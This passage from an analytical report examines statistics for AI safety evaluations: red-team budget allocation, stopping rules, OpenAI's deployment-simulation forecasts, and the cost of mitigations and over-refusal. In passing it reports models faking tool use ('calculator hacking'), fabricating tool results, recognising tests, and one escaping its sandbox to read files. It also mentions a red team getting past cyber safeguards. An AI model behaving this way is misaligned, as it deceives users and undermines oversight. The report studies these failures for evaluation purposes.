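If the observed rates determined where further attempts went, biological weapons would get none, because its 20 clean results make its estimated variance zero. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) instead draws a plausible variance for each category from its posterior before assigning each new attempt, so a category with few results still has some chance of getting more. In the paper's tests, simpler rules that relied on the early estimates could have errors more than ten times as large as those of the ideal allocation when the first samples were sparse.

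Even a good allocation of test cases by variance reduces error only a little. On a set of online comments, Morikawa and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14% compared with an equal split. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that an equal split between groups had 90.9% of the error of simple random sampling, while the paper's variance-based method had 83.7%.

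The overall average is also the wrong target for a safety table, because an error about biological weapons matters more than an equal error about sexual content. One remedy is to multiply each category's standard deviation by a severity weight. With a weight of ten, biological weapons would get almost half the budget under the shrunken rates.

The last column of the table instead allocates attempts according to the decisions the results will inform. Biological weapons get 300 attempts, enough to put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate if there are no failures. Illegal drugs get the 220 attempts for the follow-up, and the other eight categories share the rest. At a 10% failure rate, their margins of error would be about 8 points, small enough to find a large problem but too large to measure a small change. This seems a better use of the budget than minimising the error of an average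 that no one will act on.

### Looking at results before the test is finished

If a developer runs 40 attempts, checks the p-value, and runs 40 more when it isn't significant, a false positive becomes more likely, because each check is another opportunity for a significant result to occur by chance. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of ways to produce false positives, calls this practice optional stopping and cites a survey in which 15.6% of researchers admitted to it.

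Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for two equally good treatments, with equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level. He also gave the stricter per-check level that keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%.

| Number of checks | False-alarm rate with 5% at each check | Level per check for 5% overall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
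| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain. Pocock applied the correction to a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on another. The p-value was about 0.04, which would be significant in a single planned test, but with five checks it had to be below 0.016. Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

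Pocock's method requires the tester to choose the number of checks in advance. Anytime-valid methods let the tester check after every attempt and stop at any point. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies them to language models, notes that ordinary intervals can fail when results are checked this way. This flexibility requires more data, 2.15 times as many questions in Kotawala's MMLU-Pro comparisons. For the illegal drugs follow-up, the simplest plan is to set the number of prompts at 220 and test once.

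Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever it shows. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling a category until its interval is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned attempts each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. However, in a separate simulation, the underlying statistical model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

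This rule needs care when failures are rare, because a run of clean results also produces a narrow interval. When the measured score is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five so that testing continues in case there are rare successes on difficult tasks. The adjustment applies only to scores near zero, so a developer who scores safe responses as 1 and failures as 0 would need to reverse the scoring for it to cover a category that is 99.5% safe.

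## Do category rates in tests predict rates in real use?

A developer who runs 10,000 hard prompts can measure the failure rate on those prompts to within a percentage point and still not know how often real users will see a failure, because real conversations are different. OpenAI builds its challenging prompts from cases that its existing models handled badly, while most ordinary conversations never touch a prohibited topic. Failures in ordinary use are so rare that OpenAI reports them per 100,000 responses.

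### Hard prompts and ordinary conversations

Suppose that a share *s* of real responses come in conversations like the hard prompts, that the model fails on a share *h* of those, and that it fails on a share *e* of everything else. Then

failure rate in real use = *s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *e*

A test made up of hard prompts measures only *h*. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is hard (*s*), and the model fails in 10% of those (*h*) and 0.01% of the others (*e*), the hard conversations contribute one failure per 100,000 responses and the others contribute ten. Halving *h* would lower the total from 11 to 10.5, while doubling *e* would raise it to 21. Adding more hard prompts to the test would not reveal that increase.

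Williams and colleagues published both rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers.

| Category | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 |
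| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

In categories where both rates are above zero, the rate on hard prompts is between 60 and 1,200 times the rate in real use, so no single conversion factor works for every category. Violence is the second-worst category on hard prompts but the fifth-worst in real use. The model had no failures on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, yet it failed about 11 times per 100,000 responses in real use.

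The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on hard prompts about sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation, the method behind OpenAI's July forecasts, estimates a new model's rate of misbehavior in real use before release. Researchers cut each past conversation off at a randomly sampled user message and have the new model write the next response. GPT-5 Thinking grades that response in every category, and the share of responses flagged in a category is the forecast for that category. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

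Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the rates may not hold for them.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real or as tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real ones, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and 99% to 100% of those in six groups of traditional tests. Test recognition is less of a concern for OpenAI's hard prompts, which also come from real conversations.

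The study's 20 categories were 11 kinds of disallowed content and nine other behaviours, most of them deceptive, such as inventing the results of a tool. The researchers registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation and replaced those predictions on April 20, after the release, but did not look at the real rates until April 21. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

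### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, reports a median error factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as large.

For GPT-5.4, the worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again in its own past conversations, which kept the user requests the same. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated software and the real product. With a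 perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was only slightly more accurate than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one, GPT-5.2. The published rates give a median error factor of 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for GPT-5.2's rates. Across all three releases, the simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but any forecast that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will correlate well when rates vary as widely as GPT-5.4's, which ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

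### Eight of eleven and four of four

The study's main comparisons cover only the categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation's estimate was closer to the real GPT-5.4 rate than the GPT-5.2 rate was in 8 of 11 of these categories, and closer than an estimate from hard prompts in 4 of 4. These counts are also small, so the table adds exact 95% intervals and the results for all categories.

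| Comparison | Categories | Simulation closer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Against the old rate | Changed by 1.5 times or more | 8 of 11 | 39% to 94% |
| Against the old rate | All | 11 of 20 | 32% to 77% |
| Against hard prompts | Changed by 1.5 times or more | 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| Against hard prompts | All with hard prompts | 6 of 9 | 30% to 93% |

Every interval includes 50%. A method no better than a coin toss would have an 11% chance of winning at least 8 of 11 comparisons, and about a 6% chance of winning 4 of 4. The intervals are probably too narrow, because one fault in the simulation can affect several categories at once.

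Counting only large changes also favours the simulation, because it excludes the nine categories where the old rate was nearly right and almost any error would make the simulation less accurate than the old rate. The simulation was more accurate in three of those nine. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change a lot, only which ones the simulation predicts will. In the published figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the forecast was the more accurate of the two in only four of them.

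The registered test of this comparison used all 20 categories and scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. It found no evidence that the simulation predicts better than the old rate (p = 0.66). This result depends heavily on a few common types of failure. The average score would have favoured the simulation if the test had excluded fabricated facts, for which the simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 322.

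The comparison between the simulation and the hard prompts gave a p-value of 0.047. Before the researchers corrected an error that had weakened the hard-prompt estimates, the simulation had done better in eight of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.006. They made the correction after seeing the real rates, and they say the final result should not count as confirmatory. The hard-prompt estimates also suffered when a model had no failures in a category. GPT-5.4 had none on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the conversion formula predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 in real use, but the real rate was 11.4.

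### Predicting the direction of change

The simulation did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. To make these predictions, Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with one of the old model. Across three releases and nine categories, 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of those 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so for 7 (54%). Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right for 20 and the hard prompts for 16.

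Much of that lead comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the hard prompts in that category, so the hard-prompt scores tied at every release, and the study counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the hard prompts on 7. Across all 24 remaining changes, the simulation was right on 17 and the hard prompts on 16. The simulation's correct predictions on extremism also rest on very few cases. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which would be an increase from one flagged response to two if each simulation had about 200,000 responses.

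Predictions of large changes were more reliable than predictions of small ones. The predicted direction was right in 10 of 12 cases when the two simulated rates differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 10 of 15 cases when they differed by less. Comparing two simulations, as OpenAI did in July, therefore looks like a better use of the method than relying on a single forecast rate.

The most notable change in July was a predicted 40% rise in sexual content, the category with the worst prediction record in the study. The simulation had got the direction of change wrong for this category at all three releases. Random guessing would do that one time in eight for any given category, and the study covered nine categories, so this could easily be chance. OpenAI had also changed the simulation since then. Still, the earlier results give no particular reason to trust a moderate predicted rise in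 this category.

Rates in real use also change after a release. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than it did from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt. A forecast that is right for a model's second week can therefore be wrong for its sixth.

### How much error would chance produce?

OpenAI could not check its simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol against its past predictions for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since then. Instead, it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations using the same model and compared the simulated rates with the real ones. A perfect simulation would match the real rates except for chance. The median error factor was 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarer categories.

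The July card shows these errors in a funnel plot. Each point is one category and shows how often the failure occurs and how far the simulated and real rates differ. If a category's two true rates were equal, chance alone would put its point inside the shaded region about 90% of the time. The region is wide for rare failures and narrow for common ones.

The shape follows from the counts. If each side of the comparison should contain *c* flagged responses, the logarithm of each count has a variance of about 1/*c*, and the logarithm of their ratio has a variance of about 2/*c*. So 90% of the error factors should be below

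exp(1.645 × √(2/*c*))

OpenAI doesn't give the number of responses in the text of the card. The table assumes 200,000 on each side.

| True rate per 100,000 | Flags expected on each side | Median error from chance | 90% of errors below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 40 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 400 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

Even hundreds of thousands of responses can thus contain few failures in a category. On the same assumption, chance would produce a median error of 1.2 for failures that occur 14 times per 100,000, a rate close to the median for disallowed content in the GPT-5.4 study. OpenAI's statement that the errors are mostly consistent with noise is therefore plausible.

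A simulation can be inaccurate for a category even if that category's point is inside the funnel. If a failure occurs twice per 100,000 responses, a simulation that forecast double the true rate would still produce a point inside more often than not. A few points outside the funnel are also weak evidence of inaccuracy, because about one of 11 categories should land there by chance even with a perfect simulation. The errors for calculator hacking (21-fold) and fabricated facts would be far outside, because each category had dozens or hundreds of real cases and a much lower forecast.

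The check also leaves out any error that comes from users changing what they ask once they have a new model, because it replays GPT-5.5's own conversations.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Hard prompts and red teams are therefore still necessary for very rare dangers, such as serious help with a biological weapon, even though their results are a poor guide to how often failures occur. These tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not captured, and that the company paused access.

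### The self-harm scores of August 2026

The statistically significant regression on self-harm in OpenAI's August update came from a test in which an adversarial simulated user adapts to the model's replies. The share of messages that violated policy tripled, from 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no matching increase in its online experiments, and it did not report counts for either measurement in the card.

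The drop in the test could be partly chance. Messages in one conversation are related, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its significance test allowed for that. If each model had 30 conversations of ten messages, the drop would be 3.3 standard errors if the messages were independent, but only 1.4 if the correlation within conversations were 0.5. The June score may also have been unusually high by chance, since the three earlier versions scored between 0.816 and 0.852. GPT-5.6 Luna's score of 0.911 doesn't rule this out, because an unusually high June score would make both new models look worse by comparison. Running all three models on new simulated conversations, and resampling whole conversations to calculate the margins of error, would show whether the drop is real.

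The online experiments may also have been too small to detect a change. GPT-5.4 violated the self-harm policy about four times per 100,000 responses. At that rate, detecting a tripling 80% of the time would take roughly 200,000 graded responses per model. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the online counts with an interval for the change.

Both results could also be correct. If one real response in 10,000 comes in a conversation like the simulated ones, a rise from 3.3% to 9.9% in those conversations would add only 0.7 violations per 100,000 responses. Detecting that increase over a base rate of four per 100,000 would take about 16 million responses per model. A better check would be to compare the two models only on the real conversations that most resemble the simulated ones, particularly long ones in which signs of self-harm build up.

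The test and real-use measurements may also cover different things. OpenAI runs its standard tests without the product's outer safeguards, and probably did the same here, but real users talk to the model with those safeguards in place. The graders may also have differed. OpenAI could check for both effects by running the simulated users against the complete product and using the same grader for the simulated and real conversations.

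The most likely explanation seems to be that both results are correct, because it fits a third result. On OpenAI's standard self-harm test, which grades only the last response in a fixed conversation, the score barely changed, from 0.937 to 0.934. A weakness that appears only as a conversation develops would lower the score with simulated users but leave the standard score almost unchanged. Deployment simulation could miss it too, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies in each replayed conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but a problem confined to a few long conversations would hardly change an average over ordinary traffic.

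In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test with simulated users. That improvement is consistent with any of these explanations, so it doesn't explain why the August results conflicted.

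## When does a pattern in a risk category justify changing a mitigation?

Developers often have to decide on a mitigation before the evidence is settled. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Sol while its tests and online experiments still gave conflicting results about self-harm. A p-value isn't enough to base the decision on, because it doesn't reflect how bad the misbehavior is, how many legitimate users a mitigation would obstruct, or how likely the problem seemed beforehand.

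### A threshold from two costs

Let *P* be the probability, given all the evidence, that a category's true failure rate is unacceptable. Let *C* be the cost of a mitigation that turns out to be unnecessary, and *L* the loss from leaving a real problem in place. A developer who adds the mitigation has an expected loss of (1 − *P*) × *C*. One who does nothing has an expected loss of *P* × *L*. Acting is therefore better when

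*P* × *L* > (1 − *P*) × *C*, which rearranges to *P* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should change the mitigation when *P* is above 50%. If leaving a real problem unfixed is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary change, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%.

Kaur applies the same rule to releasing a model, where the loss ratio is the loss from an unsafe release divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. At a ratio of 100, release is justified only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100, which is again a probability of 1/101.

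The developer also has to say what rate is unacceptable. For the invented table, we assume that this is any rate above 20% for illegal drugs and above 1% for biological weapons. The table below uses two priors for each category. For illegal drugs, the second prior is the one fitted to all ten categories, which produced the shrunken estimate of 17%. For biological weapons, the second prior is Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%.

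| Category | Prior | Probability that the rate is unacceptable | *L*/*C* = 1 (act above 50%) | *L*/*C* = 100 (act above 1%) |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Illegal drugs, 6 of 20 | Uniform | 89% | Act | Act |
| Illegal drugs, 6 of 20 | Fitted to the table | 25% | Don't act yet | Act |
| Biological weapons, 0 of 20 | Uniform | 81% | Act | Act |
| Biological weapons, 0 of 20 | Beta(1, 99) | 30% | Don't act yet | Act |

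A rough estimate of the ratio is enough. At a probability of 25%, the decision changes when *L* is three times *C*, so the developer only has to judge whether leaving the problem would be more or less than three times as bad as an unnecessary mitigation.

### Why the clean category may come first

The ratio probably differs between the two categories. Many failures on illegal drugs might be safety advice with too much detail, so a ratio near 1 could be reasonable. Serious help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths, so a ratio of 100 may be too low. With these ratios and the more informative priors, the developer should add a mitigation for biological weapons and hold off on one for illegal drugs, even though illegal drugs had six failures and biological weapons had none.

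This happens because 20 clean attempts are only weak evidence against a rate of 1%. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, the probability of an unacceptable rate was 37% before the test and 30% after it. The developer should have added the mitigation before running any attempts, and the test gave almost no reason to remove it. Justifying its removal would take 361 attempts without a failure. Kaur's calculation for a loss ratio of 100 requires 915 because the test must distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and a clean result is evidence against both.

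On this argument, a developer could justify one mitigation after another for any sufficiently frightening category. The limit comes from how much each one achieves. If a mitigation removes a share *e* of the harm *H* and costs *C* whether or not the problem is real, it is worthwhile when

*P* × *e* × *H* > *C*

This is the same rule with *L* equal to *e* × *H* − *C*. If *H* is 100 times *C*, a mitigation that removes all the harm is worthwhile when *P* is above 1%. For a second filter that catches only a tenth of what gets past the first, *P* must be above 10%.

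### What a mitigation costs

Over-refusal is usually the largest continuing drawback of a mitigation. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares four models on harmful and benign requests, with and without its consumer site's system prompt. The last column below is based on the assumption that benign requests on sensitive subjects are 100 times as common as harmful ones.

| Model | Harmful responses prevented per 100 harmful requests | Extra refusals per 100 benign requests | Benign refusals per harmful response prevented |
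|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4.86 | 0.34 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.20 | 0.38 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.60 | 0.58 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.53 | 0.95 | 38 |

By this measure, the system prompt for Sonnet 5 is worth using only if an average harmful response is at least 38 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request. For Fable 5.1, the threshold is 7 times. The figure of 100 is a guess, and the four prompts may differ. For Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the figures without a system prompt also include runs without extended reasoning, which could explain part of the gap.

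Filters outside the model can affect many more users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that, at launch, passed Fable 5 queries on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic had tuned them conservatively and said they sometimes caught harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions where the safeguards were right to trigger, so it is only an upper limit on the share with a false alarm.

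A mitigation can also create harm in another category. Claude Opus 5 tended to explain its refusals more fully than its predecessor, which Anthropic described as an improvement in the model's card. But when Opus 5 refused to help with coordinated fake posting, it sometimes gave enough detail for a user to anticipate how platforms detect the accounts involved. A filter that blocks all advice on drug doses could also block advice on avoiding an overdose. After any change, the developer should therefore rerun the tests for every category and the over-refusal tests.

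Blocked users may also switch to another model. In ten outside red-team sessions on cyberattacks, testers gave Fable 5.1 small tasks that looked harmless. Four sessions produced a working exploit, each with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects less capable models to produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If that is right, blocking the small tasks too would prevent little of the harm (a low *e*) and obstruct ordinary programmers.

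### When to test before acting

More testing is useful for a decision only if some possible result would change it. Suppose the true rate for illegal drugs is either 10%, which is acceptable, or 30%, which isn't. The 30% rate has a probability of 25%, and *L* equals *C*. Without more data, the developer should leave the mitigation as it is, with an expected loss of 0.25*C*.

Now let the developer run 20 new attempts and act if five or more fail. This rule misses a 30% rate 24% of the time and reacts to a 10% rate 4% of the time, so the expected loss is

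0.25 × 0.24 × *L* + 0.75 × 0.04 × *C* ≈ 0.09*C*

The 20 attempts are therefore worth about 0.16*C*, while a perfect test would be worth 0.25*C*. They come this close because 10% and 30% are far apart. Distinguishing 17% from 20% would take far more attempts, but confusing those two rates would also matter less.

For biological weapons with a ratio of 100, another 20 attempts could not change this decision. If all were clean, the probability of an unacceptable rate would fall from 30% to 25%, still above the 1% threshold. Even 300 further clean attempts, the number allotted to this category in the earlier budget, would leave the probability at 1.5%. The developer should add the mitigation now and use the tests to decide whether to keep it.

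Once people are using the model, waiting for a test also adds to the expected loss. If the loss *L* would build up evenly over a year, a two-week delay on illegal drugs adds 0.25 × *C* × 2/52, or about 0.01*C*, which is much less than the test is worth. The same delay on biological weapons adds 0.30 × 100*C* × 2/52, or about 1.2*C*, which is more than the expected loss of 0.7*C* from acting unnecessarily. Before release, waiting doesn't expose users, but it may delay the launch.

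Steps that do less harm when unnecessary need less evidence because *C* is smaller. If unnecessary retraining would be as bad as leaving the drug problem alone, retraining requires a probability above 50% that the problem is real. If an unnecessary change to the system prompt would be a twentieth as bad, it requires about 5%. At a probability of 25%, the developer should change the prompt now and not retrain. The developer can also remove the new instruction after two weeks if the follow-up finds no problem, which lowers the threshold further because the users it obstructed will have lost only two weeks of normal service.

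Anthropic did something similar before releasing Opus 5. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, the model responded appropriately 69% (± 9) of the time, compared with 61% (± 10) for Opus 4.8. The category hadn't got worse, but reviewers found that the model sometimes suggested disputed substitutes for self-harm. Anthropic added instructions to the consumer site's prompt to avoid suggesting these substitutes, avoid naming methods and keep responses short where appropriate. With that prompt, the model responded appropriately 90% (± 9) of the time. The comparison covers the whole prompt, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new instructions. It does illustrate that a category's failure rate and transcripts can justify a mitigation even without a decline.

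### When one failure is enough

Some decisions depend on whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. Kaur compares the hypothesis that it can with the hypothesis that it can't. If the procedure would produce a false finding with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 1/ε.

A developer might start with a 5% probability that a model can provide serious help with a biological weapon. If specialists then reproduce a response that gives such help, and their procedure has a 1% chance of a false finding, the probability rises to 84%. The developer can act on that without knowing the failure rate. An attacker who knows the successful prompt can reuse it, so the average over a test set is a poor guide to the danger.

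Reproducing a failure matters because a red team that reads thousands of responses will find some that look dangerous only because of a grading error. The failure also has to be severe and reveal an ability that the developer didn't know about or hadn't guarded against. During outside testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. That was evidence of a capability, but Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours attacking Opus 5's cyber safeguards and completed one of the harmful example tasks, using prompting specific to that task. Anthropic doesn't expect that prompting to work readily on other tasks. Blocking that attack is reasonable, but the result isn't strong evidence that the safeguards fail generally.

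For gore, over-refusal and excessive detail about drugs, a developer rarely learns much from one more failure. Every model sometimes fails in these categories, and a single failure usually does limited harm. The total harm depends on how many failures occur in use, so the developer needs to know the failure rate.

### What makes a pattern credible

The count determines only part of *P*. The strongest additional evidence is getting the same result on fresh prompts, because the luck that made the category stand out doesn't carry over to them. Writing down a prediction before the test helps in much the same way. A developer who predicts that the next version will fail on more than 20% of drug prompts has only one comparison to make, however many categories the final table contains.

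A high rate of misbehavior that recurs across versions is weaker evidence of a problem in the models than it appears, because successive models share training data and methods and face many of the same prompts and graders. A category that is bad in four versions is unlikely to be bad by chance, but all four results could come from one badly written rubric. The tests also change. Claude Fable 5's harmless rate on the consumer site is 98.51% in Anthropic's Opus 5 card and 99.54% in its Fable 5.1 card, a gap several times the margins of error. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of the evaluations. It is therefore safer to compare models within one card than across two.

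Transcripts can reveal a mechanism, such as refusing a request and then answering most of it. But it is easy to find a plausible explanation for any category with a high failure rate after the fact. A mechanism is more convincing if it leads to a testable prediction. If academic framing causes the failures, for example, the model should fail less often when the same requests are made without it.

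Clinical researchers have turned similar considerations into a checklist. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues published ICEMAN in 2020 to judge claims that a treatment works differently in different groups of patients. For a single trial, it asks five questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference beforehand?
- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
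- Did the researchers test only a few such differences, or account for the number?
- If the groups come from a continuous measure such as age, did the researchers avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

The answers lead to an overall rating from very low to high credibility. An interaction p-value above 5% counts firmly against a claim, and one of 0.5% or less counts firmly in its favour.

The illegal drugs result does poorly on this checklist. Nobody predicted it, the previous version showed no sign of it, and illegal drugs was one of ten categories. An interaction test comparing its change with the change in the other nine categories gives a p-value of about 0.08. The claim that illegal drugs specifically got worse would have low or very low credibility. That is a good reason not to publish it as a finding, but a developer could still justify a system prompt change that takes little effort, because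 ICEMAN measures the credibility of a claim and doesn't account for the effort of acting on it.

Drug regulators use a statistical threshold only to start a review. The US Food and Drug Administration receives voluntary reports of side effects, which form a huge table of drugs and reactions where many cells contain few reports. In *Bayesian Data Mining in Large Frequency Tables*, DuMouchel (1999) divided the number of reports in each cell by the number expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, then shrank this ratio using a prior fitted to the whole table.

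A simplified version with a fixed prior adds one to both the observed and the expected number of reports. A single report where 0.01 were expected has a raw ratio of 100 and a shrunken ratio of 2. A cell with 100 reports where 20 were expected has a raw ratio of 5, which shrinks only to 4.8.

In 2002, Szarfman, Machado and O'Neill described a screen that flags a cell if its true ratio has at least a 95% probability of being above 2. In the simplified version, the 5th percentiles of the two posteriors are about 0.35 and 4.0, so the screen would flag only the second cell. Reviewers then read the individual reports and look for duplicates and other causes, such as the disease the drug treats. They may then change the label, restrict the drug, withdraw it or do nothing.

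The invented drugs category wouldn't pass this screen. Its shrunken rate is 1.7 times the average, and the 5th percentile of its posterior is slightly below the average. The screen would also pass over the clean biological weapons cell, because it doesn't account for severity. To catch severe events, the European Medicines Agency keeps a list of designated medical events, such as aplastic anaemia, that reviewers examine even when the number of reports is below the statistical threshold. An AI developer could keep a similar list of failures that specialists always read.

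### Illegal substances in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the model's card, Anthropic added a test category for illegal and controlled substances and reported that the model failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed almost all of the 1.4-point fall in the overall harmless rate to this category.

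The size of the fall fits that explanation. If the prompts were split equally among the 16 policy areas that Anthropic later reported, a 20-point rise in this category's failure rate would lower the overall score by 1.25 points. The explanation also fits the results on Anthropic's harder set of prompts, which had none on illegal substances. The two models scored almost the same on that set, 99.14% and 99.19%.

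Chance doesn't plausibly explain the gap between 5% and 25%. Even if the prompts were so similar that each model had effectively only 100 independent attempts, the gap would be about four standard errors. The harmless rate was also similar in all seven languages, so the problem wasn't confined to one of them.

The same weakness appeared in the cards for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. It accounts for most of the 1.67 points by which Fable 5.1 trailed Opus 5 overall. If the test cases were split equally among categories, Fable 5.1's failure rate in that category was at least 13 points higher than Opus 5's. The transcripts also show how the failures happened, with models refusing a request and then giving procedural detail.

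Anthropic says the consumer site's system prompt partially mitigates the problem for Opus 5 and substantially mitigates it for Fable 5.1. The overall results support the claim about Fable 5.1. With the prompt, it failed on 0.47% of all harmful requests, so even if every failure were about drugs, the failure rate in that category would be about 7.5%. The extra refusals of benign requests could also be concentrated in that category. If they all were, its over-refusal rate would be about 5%.

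The behaviour is real, and the system prompt greatly reduces it. It is less clear whether the behaviour does much harm, because the grading was conservative. Retraining the model to withhold every procedural detail would need better evidence than these cards contain. A sensible next step would be for specialists to sort a sample of flagged responses into those that help someone obtain or use drugs and those that only make drug use less dangerous. Developers who reach the model through Anthropic's API, its interface for outside software, don't get the consumer site's prompt automatically, so they have more reason to add their own instructions.

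### Gore and sexual content in OpenAI's August update

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol performed worse on gore and disallowed sexual content. The share of unsafe responses on sexual content rose from 3.0% to 8.6%, which would be significant at the 5% level with about 130 conversations per version. On gore it rose from 17.3% to 23.5%, which would be significant with about 320 per version. Both sample sizes assume that each version was tested on separate, independent conversations. A test that paired the two versions on the same prompts could need fewer.

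The results of OpenAI's other tests are mixed. In tests of behaviour towards users under 18, Sol scored slightly better than its predecessor on both subjects. On image inputs, its score for erotic content fell from 1.000 to 0.986. The July simulation predicted a rise in sexual content, but that prediction was for an earlier version of Sol, and the simulation had a poor record in that category. The evidence for a real decline therefore seems moderately good for sexual content and weaker for gore.

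OpenAI added a system-level mitigation for sexual content, meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users. This fits the decision rule, because the measured failure rate had almost tripled and OpenAI could add the protection outside the model. The published evidence doesn't establish how well the mitigation works, because OpenAI reported neither a score with it active nor an over-refusal rate for requests it might block by mistake, such as questions about sexual health.

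For gore, OpenAI mentions extra protection only for users it believes may be under 18. That is defensible if gore does little harm to adults, though OpenAI doesn't give this as its reason. The self-harm decline in the same card should require less evidence than either to justify changing a mitigation, despite the conflicting online results, because the possible harm is much greater.

Extremism may deserve another test even though OpenAI didn't list it as an exception in the main table. On text, the score fell from the predecessor's 0.943 to 0.906 for Sol and 0.925 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On images, it fell from 0.982 to 0.950 for Sol and 0.930 for Luna. OpenAI describes Luna's image result as a minor regression with "low statistical significance". These four drops are not independent evidence. Both models also scored lower than their predecessor in all four image categories, so the problem may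 be a general one with images. Testing a few hundred new extremism prompts would take little effort and could settle whether the category needs a mitigation.

### Surveillance, biological weapons and extremism in Fable 5.1

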